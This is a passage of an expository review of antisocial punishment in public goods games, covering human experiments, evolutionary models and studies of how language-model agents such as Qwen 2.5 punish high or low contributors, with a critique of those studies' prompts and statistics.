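# Do AI Agents Punish Cooperators? Evidence from Language Models and Reinforcement Learners

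## Punishment of high contributors in human experiments, and four explanations of it

Antisocial punishment means paying to harm somebody who has contributed as much to a common good as the punisher, or more. Economists and psychologists know it mainly from laboratory games in which people share a group project and can then spend part of their earnings to cut the earnings of others. Early research on these games concentrated on the punishment of free riders, who give little or nothing but still collect a share of what the rest produce. This punishment costs the punisher and tends to raise later contributions, so it seemed to partly explain how strangers cooperate. But some players punished the people who gave most. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in the review *Homo homini lupus?*, trace the earliest record of this to an experiment published by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner in 1992.

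Software agents now play the same games. Some are large language models, and others learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Studies of whether they too punish generous players take their game, measures and proposed motives from experiments on people.

### The public goods game with a punishment stage

In a public goods game, each player has some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, gave each player in a group of four 20 tokens. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. It therefore produced 1.6 tokens for the group, but a player always earned more by keeping it. Each player ended the round with 20 tokens if all four kept everything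 and 32 if all four contributed everything.

The players then saw what the others had contributed, and each could assign between zero and ten deduction points to each of the others. A point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target. A player's payoff for one round is:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all contributions) − points dealt − 3 × points received

Suppose that players A, B, C and D contribute 10, 14, 8 and 11 tokens. The pot holds 43 tokens, and each player receives 17.2 from it. A then assigns two punishment points to B, the highest contributor.

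| Player | Contribution | Payoff before punishment | Payoff after A punishes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| B | 14 | 23.2 | 17.2 |
| C | 8 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| D | 11 | 26.2 | 26.2 |

A has 2 fewer tokens, but A's lead over B has grown from 4 to 8. Each point of punishment takes 3 tokens from the target and 1 from the punisher, so it shifts the gap between them by 2 in the punisher's favour. But A has lost ground against the bystanders. D was one token behind A and is now one token ahead. Even for a player who cares only about rank, whether punishing helps here depends on whom the player wants to beat.

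### Sixteen participant pools

Herrmann and colleagues ran this game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, including Boston, Zurich, Chengdu, Samara, Athens and Muscat. They chose students of similar age and class background so that differences in results between cities would not simply reflect differences in who took part. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Participants were anonymous and did not learn who had punished them.

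All sixteen pools showed some antisocial punishment, but the amount ranged from very little in Boston to a great deal in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some pools, participants punished people who had matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as they punished free riders. The pools differed much less in how they treated free riders. The differences between pools were highly significant for antisocial punishment but only marginally significant for the punishment of free riding, after controlling for the size of the contribution gap, the round and the participants' backgrounds.

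Without punishment, average contributions in the sixteen pools ranged from 4.9 tokens (Melbourne) to 11.5 (Copenhagen), and contributions fell over the rounds in almost every pool. With punishment, the averages ranged more widely, from 5.7 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Melbourne's average rose to 14.1, while those of Athens, Riyadh and Muscat were slightly lower than without punishment. The punishment option raised contributions at least weakly in eleven pools and made no significant difference in the other five. Pools with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower average contributions (rank correlation −0.90).

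That correlation alone doesn't show that antisocial punishment reduced contributions. Herrmann and colleagues also found that the pools which later spent most on antisocial punishment contributed less in the first round of the punishment game, before anybody had experienced a deduction. Some of the low giving therefore came before the punishment, perhaps because people expected it. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports a later experiment on a two-person game in which the experimenters set the proportion of cooperators. More cooperation brought more antisocial punishment, the reverse of the pattern across societies. The paper suggests that low cooperation may be an effect of antisocial punishment and not its cause. There is better evidence at the level of single groups that antisocial punishment reduces contributions. Among 273 groups, each extra point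 of average antisocial punishment went with about 2.2 fewer tokens of average contribution in the later rounds, and about 1.3 fewer once Herrmann and colleagues had controlled for the pool.

Antisocial punishment was also harsher in participant pools from countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, which the study measured by how strongly survey respondents condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Sylwester and colleagues point out that national income, inequality and several cultural indices show much the same pattern, and that data from sixteen cities can't establish which of these factors is responsible.

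The payoff rule matters as well as the culture. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran the game in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is traditionally high, and found that it harmed cooperation, as in earlier studies. When they changed only the payoff rule, so that the lowest contribution in the group determined what everyone got, participants punished less and the option to punish raised contributions substantially.

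### Who counts as a high contributor

Herrmann and colleagues compared the target's contribution with the punisher's. They called the act punishment of free riding if the target gave less, and antisocial punishment if the target gave the same or more. Other researchers compare the target's contribution with the group average, and one could also use a fixed cut-off, such as half the endowment. The same act can be classified differently depending on the comparison used.

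The same four players contribute 10.75 tokens on average. If C, who gave 8, punishes A, who gave 10, the punishment is antisocial by the first measure because A gave more than C. It is not antisocial by the group average, because A gave less than the average. With a cut-off of 10 tokens, A is a high contributor, and with a cut-off of 15, nobody in the group is. If B, who gave 14, punishes D, who gave 11, the punishment is antisocial by the group average but not by the first measure, because D gave more than the average but less than B.

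Punishment counts as antisocial whenever the target gave at least as much as the punisher, and this definition needs care when applied to machines. If two players who both gave nothing punish each other, both acts count as antisocial, although no generous player was punished. A player who contributes zero and punishes at random will also produce only antisocial punishment, since every possible target has given at least as much. A high rate of antisocial punishment can therefore come from hostility to high contributors or from careless punishment by low ones. To tell which, one has to compare how much punishment the high and low contributors in the same group received.

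### Revenge and pre-emptive retaliation

Herrmann and colleagues favoured revenge as the explanation for most of their pools. In their anonymous game, a free rider who has just lost tokens does not know who took them, but can guess that it was probably a high contributor. To test this explanation, they regressed the antisocial punishment that participants dealt in one round on the punishment those participants had received in the round before, controlling for what punisher and target had contributed. Over all pools, the relation was positive and highly significant. Within individual pools, it was highly significant in seven, weakly significant in two, positive but not significant in six, and slightly negative in one.

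This is decent evidence that being punished provokes punishment, but weaker evidence about whom the punished player means to retaliate against. Sylwester and colleagues call such revenge blind because players can only guess who punished them. They also note that some participants punished cooperators in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. A player who has just received deductions has also fallen behind the others, so a wish to catch up could produce some of the same correlation.

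Some experiments reveal who punished whom and let players respond. Sylwester and colleagues describe one by Nikiforakis (2008), which added a stage in which players could punish only those who had just punished them. Many did, and players who had been punished antisocially were more likely to retaliate than those punished for contributing little. *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2006), which uses "perverse" for the punishment of high contributors, describes an experiment in which players could punish one another for how they had punished. High contributors then received less punishment. But players also misdirected punishment in the new stage, and the net gain in contributions was small and not significant.

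Unlike revenge, which responds to past punishment, pre-emptive retaliation targets people who are expected to punish, before they do. Free riders have good reason to expect punishment from high contributors, so the targets would be the same as in revenge. Human evidence that isolates this motive is hard to find, but existing studies support the conditions for it. Gächter and Herrmann (2009), in a comparison of Swiss and Russian participants that Sylwester and colleagues review, found that people in both countries could accurately predict the local level of antisocial punishment, so players do form expectations about who will punish whom. In Nikiforakis's experiment, players punished free riders much less when the free riders could retaliate, which means that the threat of retaliation deters would-be punishers.

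Deterrence of that kind, however, requires the target to know who punished them. In the game of Herrmann and colleagues, all punishment decisions in a round were simultaneous and anonymous, so a free rider who punished a cooperator could neither stop the cooperator from punishing in that round nor deter them from punishing that particular free rider later. At most, the punishment could make high contributors more timid in general. Punishment of cooperators in the first round is consistent with pre-emption, but equally consistent with other motives, such as spite.

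### Spite

A spiteful player pays to lower another player's payoff in order to do better by comparison. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, designed a test for this motive based on the price of punishment. If spending one token removes *f* tokens from the target, the gap between the two players changes by *f* − 1 in the punisher's favour. Punishment therefore widens the gap at *f* = 3 but leaves it unchanged at *f* = 1, where a player who cares only about the difference has no reason to punish.

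The participants, students in Zurich, played a three-person prisoner's dilemma once. Each player earned 36 if all cooperated and 20 if all defected. A lone defector earned 44, and the two cooperators earned 24 each. A single punishment stage followed. In the high-sanction treatment, each token spent on punishment removed 3⅓ tokens from a cooperator or 2.5 from a defector; in the low-sanction treatment, it removed 1 from either. Because there was only one punishment stage, players had no earlier punishment to avenge and no later one to prevent, which rules out revenge and pre-emptive retaliation as explanations.

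In the high-sanction treatment, 16 of 47 defectors (34 percent) punished cooperators, while none of 46 did in the low-sanction treatment. Among cooperators, 68.5 percent punished defectors in the high-sanction treatment and 59.6 percent did in the low-sanction treatment, where those who punished spent about two and a half times as much to inflict nearly the same loss. So cooperators seem to have wanted defectors to suffer even when punishing was expensive, while defectors seem to have paid to punish only when it improved their relative position.

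About 40 percent of the defectors punished other defectors, even though cooperators were cheaper to punish. This is what spite predicts, since a spiteful player resents everyone's payoff. It also makes dislike of generosity an unlikely reason for these sanctions.

The drop from 34 percent to zero has not appeared in every study. Sylwester and colleagues compare it with a study of Dutch speakers by Egas and Riedl (2008), in which sanctions against more cooperative players made up 28 percent of all punishment when each token spent removed three from the target. The share was still around 20 percent when cost and damage were equal, and 13 percent when punishment cost the punisher three times what it took from the target. In that last case, each point of punishment leaves the punisher worse off relative to the target, so a wish to get further ahead cannot explain it. Carpenter (2007) likewise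 found that American free riders who punished cooperators ignored the price. Spite aimed at getting further ahead probably explains much of antisocial punishment, but not all of it.

In another experiment in the review, Masclet and colleagues (2003) let players express disapproval with points that took away no money. Low contributors still received them, but high contributors no longer did. People who punish high contributors evidently want to harm them, since these points should have been enough to send a message. Sylwester and colleagues conclude from this and similar findings that antisocial punishment is a form of aggression, which people use to compete for status.

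### Do-gooder derogation

People can also be hostile to a generous person because of the generosity itself. Someone who gives a lot makes others look stingy or raises what the group will expect of them, and they resent it. Psychologists call this do-gooder derogation. Unlike spite, it should be aimed at high contributors in particular.

Parks and Stone (2010), in *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, came upon punishment of high contributors by accident while studying how people tolerate group members who abuse a common resource. WSU News, the news service of Parks's university, describes the set-up. Psychology students received points that they could keep or exchange for meal vouchers, and they learned that giving up points improved the group's chance of a cash reward. Each student believed they were playing with four others, but the experimenters had invented these players.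 Most of the invented players swapped one point for one voucher, but one often either took many vouchers for nothing or gave up many points and took few vouchers.

Most students did not want to work with the greedy player again, as expected, but most did not want to work with the unselfish player either. Follow-up studies ruled out the explanation that the unselfish player merely seemed confused or unpredictable. Some students said the unselfish player made them look bad, and others saw a rule breaker. The students only had to say that they wanted to be rid of the player, so the study leaves open whether people would pay to hurt the player.

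*Why Hate the Good Guy?* (Pleasant and Barclay, 2018) tested whether people punish top cooperators more when they are competing to be chosen as partners. Participants played a public goods game with punishment. In one condition, an observer saw their contributions and would choose one of them as a partner for a later game in which a trustworthy partner was valuable, so players competed to look cooperative. In *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*, an article for The Conversation, Barclay reports that top cooperators received five times as much punishment with an observer as without one. The punishment led them to cooperate less afterwards. Differences in contributions and confusion about the rules did not explain the result, and the Association for Psychological Science reports in *You're Making Us Look Bad!* that the researchers also checked for revenge.

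In most of the sixteen-city pools, among people who had given at least as much as the punisher, those who gave more received less punishment. Resentment of do-gooders should produce the opposite pattern. Herrmann and colleagues offer a kinder explanation, that some players punish their equals to push them into giving more. Pleasant and Barclay's result also suggests that resentment of do-gooders depends a good deal on having an audience that is choosing partners, which the anonymous game lacked.

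The four motives can coexist, and there may be others. Herrmann and colleagues also mention a taste for dominance, suspicion of people who seem too generous, and a dislike of anyone who deviates from the group in either direction. Sylwester and colleagues calculate that more than half of the participants in Muscat, Athens, Samara and Riyadh punished both free riders and cooperators during the ten rounds. This fits general aggression better than a grudge against one type of player.

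### What evolutionary models add

Other researchers have used models to study whether antisocial punishment could spread in a population. In these models, simple strategies play the game against one another, and players copy the strategies that earn more. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, note that most such models exclude antisocial strategies, and that this makes punishment look better than it otherwise would. Sylwester and colleagues report that when Rand and colleagues (2010) added antisocial punishers to a simple model, cooperation collapsed and antisocial punishment became the dominant strategy.

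Something similar happens in the optional public goods game, where players may stay out of the project. According to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), cooperation in this game is about as likely when antisocial punishment is possible as when there is no punishment. Most of the punishers are players who stay out. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) summarises the earlier finding that these loners protect themselves from invasion by cooperators by punishing contributors.

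How much antisocial punishment harms cooperation depends on who interacts with whom. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) placed four strategies on a square grid: cooperators and defectors who never punish, cooperators who punish defectors, and defectors who punish cooperators. Each player belonged to overlapping five-player groups of neighbours. When the pot multiplied contributions by 3.8, cooperators could survive by clustering together, and antisocial punishment had little effect. At a multiplier of 3.0, they could not survive by clustering alone, and when the grid held only the two punishing strategies, cooperation died out at every fine and cost the model allowed.

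With all four strategies present, cooperators who punished could still take over the whole grid for a sizeable range of fines and costs, because defectors who did not punish shielded them. In a mixed group, both kinds of defector receive the same share of the pot, but only those who punish cooperators bear the cost of punishing. The non-punishing defectors therefore formed a thin layer around each cluster of cooperators who punished and kept the punishing defectors away. This result depends on stable neighbours. In a population where everybody meets everybody, all cooperators disappeared whenever the multiplier was below the group size.

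In the models by García, Hilbe and Traulsen that Sylwester and colleagues review, adding individual reputations also selected against every kind of punishment except punishment of free riders. The players in these models have no psychological motives. A rule that harms cooperators spreads because it benefits the players who follow it, or because others copied it before it stopped benefiting them. So a pattern of punishment that looks vindictive can arise in artificial agents without anything resembling a grudge.

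### Two kinds of artificial player

A language-model agent is a large language model that an experimenter prompts to play a game. The model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. The prompt gives the rules, the contributions so far and the options, and the experimenter treats the model's written answer as its move. The model's parameters normally stay fixed during play, so it reacts to earlier rounds only to the extent that the prompt describes them, and a change of wording can change the move. The model can't exchange the tokens it earns in the game for anything. Its training text very probably includes accounts of human public goods experiments, so it is hard to know whether a humanlike choice responds to the situation or reproduces those accounts. Many models will also give a reason for a move if asked, but the same process generates that reason,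 so varying the cost of punishment, the order of events or the presence of an audience is a better way to identify a motive.

A reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge of the game and behaves more or less at random. It receives numerical rewards for its actions, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to higher reward more frequent, often over many thousands of rounds. Researchers usually place such agents in small grid worlds, where they move about, collect resources and let a common stock recover or run down. One agent punishes another by firing a beam that fines it, displaces it or removes it for a time. The designer chooses the reward, which may be only the agent's own harvest or may include a bonus for punishing the agents that the rest of the group punishes. If it includes that bonus, the design already partly determines who punishes whom.

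## A direct test: which players do Qwen agents punish?

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had language models play Herrmann and colleagues' game and checked whether agents that contributed more were punished more. They were at three of the six model sizes. At two other sizes, a player's contribution made almost no difference to how much it was punished, and the largest model punished low contributors more.

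The paper is a working draft by a single independent researcher, Teo, and covers punishment only in an appendix. The main text is about whether language models reason about other players as people do. It uses "level-k" theory, which ranks players by how many steps of the others' reasoning they work through. Teo calls the punishment result a secondary observation that needs replication.

### The agents and the game

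Every agent ran on Qwen 2.5, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released for anyone to download. The models range in size from 0.5 billion (0.5B) to 32 billion (32B) parameters, the values that training adjusts. Teo used one family so that differences between the agents would reflect size and not the training methods of different companies. Group size, number of rounds and payoffs were the same as in the human game. The design has 24 groups, or 96 players, for each combination of settings, to match the number of participants in St. Gallen, one of the sixteen human pools.

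The four players in a group are copies of the same model with the same instructions. They contribute different amounts only because the model's output is partly random and each copy's prompt lists the history from that copy's position. A copy that contributes 8 tokens could as easily have contributed 14, so a free rider in this experiment isn't a selfish character who might resent a generous one.

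The agents also need punishment less to keep contributions up. Without it, human contributions in St. Gallen fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the agents' contributions rose slightly on average at every size.

### What the punishment prompt contains

After all agents contribute, each receives a second prompt. In Teo's printed example, the agent has put 10 tokens in the pot, and members A, B and C have put in 14, 8 and 11. The prompt then gives the punishment rule from the human game, with the same limit of 10 points per target, cost to the punisher and anonymity. The agent must answer with only one number per member.

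The punishment prompt doesn't explain what the pot is for, what anyone has earned or how many rounds remain, and it lists no earlier contributions or punishment. The rules of the public goods game appear in the prompt for the contribution decision, but the punishment prompt doesn't repeat them, and Teo states that the appendix reproduces every prompt exactly. Unless the software kept both prompts in one conversation, the model chose whom to punish without being told that a token in the pot helps the others. A person who has just played the game knows that the member who put in 14 was generous, but a model with only this prompt would have to infer it from the prompt's resemblance to experiments in its training text.

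*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a game with the same group size, endowment and number of rounds, but its prompt gives agents more information, listing the contribution stage, the payoff rule and the punishment stage together. But the prompt also instructs the model to maximise its own score, which makes it harder to tell whether any punishment reflects the model's own inclination.

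### The targeting slope

To find out who received the punishment, Teo fitted a straight line through the data:

punishment received = *a* + *b* × target's contribution

The number *b* is the targeting slope, the change in punishment for each extra token the target contributed. If it is positive, high contributors received more punishment than low contributors. It needs no cut-off for who counts as a high contributor and, unlike a count of antisocial acts, compares high and low contributors directly. But it doesn't identify the punishers, who could be low contributors, high contributors or both.

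| Model size | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 | Retaliation correlation | Change in final contribution (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| 1.5B | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 | −2.20 |
| 3B | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −2.32 |
| 7B | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 | −1.97 |
| 14B | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 | −2.18 |
| 32B | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.51 |

The retaliation correlation compares the punishment a player received in one round with the punishment it dealt in the next. The last column gives the average final-round contribution with a punishment stage minus the average without one.

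In a group of 1.5B agents, a slope of 0.62 predicts that a player who contributes 15 tokens will receive 6.2 more punishment points than one who contributes 5, or about 2 more from each of the three other players. At 3 tokens a point, the more generous player loses an extra 18.6 tokens. That player was already 10 tokens behind, because both receive the same share of the pot, and now trails by 28.6. This assumes that Teo measured punishment in points. The appendix doesn't give the unit, and if he measured it in tokens lost, the extra loss is only 6.2 tokens.

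For the 32B model, each extra token a player contributes is associated with 0.25 fewer punishment points, which saves the player 0.75 tokens. Contributing that token costs 0.6 tokens after the return from the pot. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the 32B agents punished low contributors just enough to make contributing profitable, but their contributions still fell slightly.

The round-1 slope of 1.41 is unlikely to hold over the whole range of contributions. A ten-token difference between two players' contributions would mean 14.1 extra points and a loss of 42 tokens, but a player earns only 32 tokens in a round where everybody contributes everything. Perhaps most first-round contributions were close together, so the slope was estimated from differences of a token or two.

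### How much weight the slopes can bear

Teo gives standard errors for the main regressions in the paper but none for the targeting slopes. Their likely size depends on how much the contributions varied. Roughly,

standard error of *b* = *s* / (*d* × √*n*)

where *s* is the scatter of punishment around the line, *d* is the standard deviation of contributions and *n* is the number of players. Suppose that there are 96 players and that *s* is 5 points. If contributions have a standard deviation of 5 tokens, the standard error is about 0.1, and a slope of 0.54 is well clear of zero. If the standard deviation is 1 token, the standard error is about 0.5, and the same slope could easily be chance. These values are invented, because Teo doesn't report the spread of contributions in the punishment runs. He does find in the main text that copies of one model bunch around a single value, which points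 towards the larger error. The slopes for all rounds draw on ten times as many observations, but the same groups supply all ten, so they add less information than their number suggests.

The appendix also mentions no adjustment for the round or the group in those all-round slopes. Without one, a positive slope can appear even when nobody targets high contributors. For example, every player might contribute 8 tokens and receive 2 points in an early round, then contribute 16 and receive 6 in a late round. All players are treated alike within each round, but a line through the pooled data has a slope of 0.5, close to what Teo found at 7B. Comparing players within the same group and round would settle this without new runs, and Teo offers the data and code on request.

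Another problem is that the program that extracts numbers from the agents' text replies recorded zero points when it found none. Teo concludes that the overall level of punishment is a lower bound and that the slopes are little affected because they are relative measures. This understates the effect on the slopes. If the program fails on a random half of the answers, the slope shrinks by half, and small models probably break the required format more often than large ones. The slope near zero at 0.5B could therefore mean that the model punished everyone alike or that much of its output was unreadable. The appendix gives no failure rates, so the sizes are hard to compare. Failures that depend on the contributions would be worse, since they could bias the slope in either direction.

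Compression may also affect the results. Teo ran the models in the main study at two levels of numerical precision, and the 3B model was very sensitive to the difference. In a separate guessing game, it answered about 0.9 at the lower precision and about 44.5 at the higher. The appendix doesn't state which precision the punishment runs used, so the flat slope at 3B may be an artifact of compressing that model.

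### Round 1 and retaliation

Teo argues that the agents don't retaliate. The retaliation correlations lie between −0.13 and 0.12, and he writes that the models with the strongest antisocial pattern already show it in round 1, before anyone has been punished. He concludes that these agents punish the most conspicuous contributor by reflex.

The round-1 claim holds for the 1.5B and 14B models, whose first-round slopes exceed 1. It fails for the 7B model, which has the second-highest slope over all rounds (0.54) but a first-round slope of −0.54. Unless the negative slope is noise, the 7B agents punished low contributors more in round 1.

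The printed punishment prompt also undercuts both parts of the argument. It contains no record of punishment received in any round, so an agent could not have known that it had anything to avenge. Agents without that information would be expected to show a correlation near zero, whether or not they would retaliate if they had it. Punishment could still have an indirect effect, because the history in the contribution prompt includes the agent's earnings. If these reflect deductions, a punished agent might contribute less, and the next punishment prompt would show it that lower contribution. This is much less direct than in the human experiment, where participants learned after each round how many punishment points they had received. Herrmann and colleagues also controlled for contributions when they looked for revenge, while Teo reports a plain correlation.

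The prompt doesn't give the round number either, so a model shown the same four contributions faces the same decision in round 1 and round 9. If its slope changes from −0.54 in the first round to 0.54 overall, the cause must be different contributions in later rounds, the pooling of rounds that differ, or chance. For the same reason, a positive slope in round 1 doesn't show how agents behave specifically when they have no history, because they never see earlier rounds at the punishment stage.

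To test retaliation properly, an experimenter could add one line to the prompt stating how many tokens the agent lost to punishment in the previous round. The experimenter could set that number at random and see whether larger losses led the agent to punish more, and whom it punished.

### Contributions and the four wordings

In Teo's human benchmark, a punishment stage raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. Among the agents, contributions fell at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

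The comparison is a little unfair to the agents. Their contributions don't decay, so they still gave between 8 and 15.6 tokens in the final round without punishment. With a maximum of 20, none of the six models could have raised its contributions by 12. The human figure also comes from places where punishment works well, unlike Athens, Riyadh or Muscat. Still, every model could have raised its contributions by at least 4 tokens, and none raised them at all under the wording Teo used for this comparison.

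Teo suggests that punishing high contributors cancels the disciplinary effect of punishment. This fits the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models, but contributions fell most at 3B, where high and low contributors received the same punishment. The contribution prompt may be a simpler explanation. None of the printed versions mentions a punishment stage, and Teo prints no separate version for the games that had one. If the agents received the printed prompts, they contributed without knowing that anybody could punish them. They would not have faced the threat that raises contributions among people, and would have seen only that their earnings had shrunk.

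To test whether the word "punishment" itself affects the agents, Teo also ran four versions of the punishment prompt, with identical costs and effects, at four model sizes. Depending on the version, agents could "punish" the others with punishment points, "deduct" from them with deduction points, "charge" them fees, or "assign points" to them. The table shows the average final-round contribution, in tokens, next to the average without a punishment stage.

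| Model size | No punishment stage | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Of the four wordings, "punishment" is the harshest, yet contributions are highest under it at 1.5B, 14B and 32B, and lowest only at 7B. Teo infers that the economic cost of the sanction lowers contributions, not the connotations of the word.

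The table does not fully support the second half of that inference. The cost is the same in all four versions, yet at 14B the average contribution ranges from 5.92 to 10.70 tokens. That spread is more than twice the fall that Teo attributes to the punishment stage at this size. At 7B, the average contribution under the "fee" version rises slightly, from 15.56 to 16.03, instead of falling. Either the wording matters for some reason other than how harsh it sounds, or the averages vary a good deal by chance. If they do vary that much by chance, the falls of about 2 tokens may be due to chance too.

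The contributions in the table's "deduction" column are exactly the figures that Teo uses elsewhere for the game with punishment, so the headline comparison comes from agents that could "deduct", which is close to the neutral language of the human experiment. The targeting slopes cover the same six sizes and most probably come from the same runs, with the same wording, though Teo doesn't state this. He says the slope changed substantially with the wording, but he doesn't give the slope for each wording. Those would be the most useful missing numbers, because they would help show what the models were doing when they assigned points.

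### Echoed numbers and misread points

Two more ordinary processes could produce a positive slope even if the agents aren't hostile to generous players. Both are inferences from the prompts. Teo doesn't propose either, and neither appears to have been tested on punishment decisions.

The models may echo the numbers in the prompt, which lists each member's contribution and then asks for a number for each member. A model that tends to follow a large number with another large number would give more points to whoever contributed more, regardless of what the points do. According to *CBEval* (2024), a study of cognitive biases in language models, several high numbers in a prompt may lead a model to produce high numbers afterwards. Its examples are estimates and counts, such as the number of jellybeans in a hidden jar, so it is a guess that the same effect applies to choices among players.

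Echoing would explain why the slope is steep at 1.5B in round 1 and, if larger models copy less, why it turns negative at 32B. It explains the other sizes badly. The 0.5B model should echo the most, but its slope is close to zero. The limit of 10 points may be part of the reason. An agent that copies a contribution of 14 gives an answer outside the permitted range, and Teo doesn't explain how the program handled such answers. If it recorded them as zero, the models that echoed most would seem not to punish the highest contributors.

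The prompt could test this by listing what each member kept instead of what each put in the pot. The member who put in 14 tokens kept 6, and the one who put in 8 kept 12. An agent that targets generous players would still give more punishment points to the first member, while one that echoes the listed numbers would give more to the second.

The models may instead be misreading the points as an award. In ordinary text, people give points to those who did well, and a model following this pattern would give the most to the best contributor. Small models would be the most likely to make this mistake, and the 32B model, which punished low contributors more, may just have read the instructions correctly. The "points" version is the easiest to misread, since only the clause about removing 3 tokens shows that the points do harm. Contributions under that version are the lowest or second-lowest of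 the four at every size, as might happen if agents took tokens from contributors while meaning to reward them. But this pattern was picked out afterwards from sixteen averages, so it is only weak evidence.

If the slopes come from the "deduction" version, however, misreading is less plausible, because that prompt uses the word "deduct" and states that each point removes tokens. A 1.5B model might still get this wrong, but it would be more surprising if a 14B model did. Teo doesn't report checking whether the agents understood the rule. One could ask each model how many tokens a member has left after receiving 2 points, or run a version in which each point adds 3 tokens. A model that gives the same points in both versions isn't responding to their effect.

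### Later experiments with the same kind of game

No later study appears to have repeated Teo's regression or reported how punishment varies with the target's contribution in this game, for either 2026 models or older ones. The closest work measures how much agents contribute when punishment is possible, but not whom they punish.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models with the same group size, endowment, return and punishment price. The models included Qwen 2.5 at 7B and 14B and several of the newer Qwen3 models. The option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. In the typical model, agents bought punishment in nearly every run, and contributions fell furthest in the models whose agents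 spent the most on it (rank correlation −0.84). The 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3 never punished anybody, and their contributions didn't change.

This supports Teo's finding that a punishment stage fails to raise contributions in small open models. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents respond to being punished in the opposite way from people, but that doesn't follow without knowing whom they punished. If the punishment fell mainly on high contributors, giving less would be a sensible response, and people also contribute less in groups with much antisocial punishment. He has published the transcripts of the runs (8,220 files), so other researchers should be able to work out who was punished.

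The two studies also found different results for the models they share. Without punishment, Teo's 7B agents contributed more in the final round than his 14B agents, 15.6 tokens against 12.5. In Bin Tareaf's runs the order is reversed, with about 9.6 tokens at 7B and 15.8 at 14B. The rules were the same, so the difference must come from the prompts, the settings or chance. When Bin Tareaf changed just the format of the agent's persona, a short description of who it is meant to be, from a sentence to a table, the 7B model's contributions rose by 21 percent of the endowment, or about 4 tokens. That is twice the fall that Teo measured at this size when he added punishment. A targeting slope measured with a single prompt could be just as sensitive to how the prompt is written.

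A larger model contributed more when the game had a punishment stage, as people often do. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams whose members all receive the same reward, and had it play a public goods game at different points in its training. Without punishment, average contributions reached 81 percent of the endowment, fell to 31 percent later in training and then recovered to about half. With a punishment stage, they stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout. Zarov and colleagues don't break down punishment by target, and a targeting slope would be hard to estimate because almost everyone contributed almost everything.

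## Language models that may reward, punish or do nothing

In the games that Teo and Bin Tareaf ran, an agent could only punish another player or leave it alone. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, also let agents reward each other, and let them join a group that didn't allow punishment. Every model they tested used rewards more than punishment, while people in a very similar game did the opposite. The paper doesn't break down punishment by the target's contribution, so it doesn't show directly whom the agents punished, although its payoff figures narrow down the possibilities.

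### Two groups to choose from

Seven agents, all running on the same model, play for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joins either a group with sanctions or a group without them. Each group then plays its own public goods game, with 20 tokens per agent and a multiplier of 1.6, as in Herrmann and colleagues' game. Afterwards, each agent receives another 20 tokens. Agents in the group without sanctions keep them. Agents in the sanctioning group see what the other members contributed and can spend the tokens to reward or punish them. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target.

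A reward only moves a token from one player to another. Two agents that send each other 10 tokens end up where they started, whereas every token spent on punishment destroys 4 in total. Giving a token also lowers the giver's total by 2 relative to the recipient's, so an agent that mainly wanted to beat the others would have no reason to reward them unless it expected rewards in return.

The design comes from an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in which 84 people played in groups of twelve for 30 rounds. At the start, 63 percent of participants were in the group without sanctions. By the last round, 93 percent were in the sanctioning group, where they contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the group without sanctions. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reprints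 these results alongside those of a replication with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, five of which met all the criteria for a successful replication.

Gürerk (2007) describes how this came about in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*. Cooperative participants punished free riders harshly in the early rounds, which reduced everyone's earnings, but later the threat of punishment was enough to deter free riding. In a group that could only reward, contributions started fairly high and then fell.

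### Contributions and punish-to-reward ratios

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their simulations between January and March 2025 on models released in 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may well behave differently. Four of the models answer directly. The o1 and o3-mini models are "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, and o3-mini has three settings for how long it does this.

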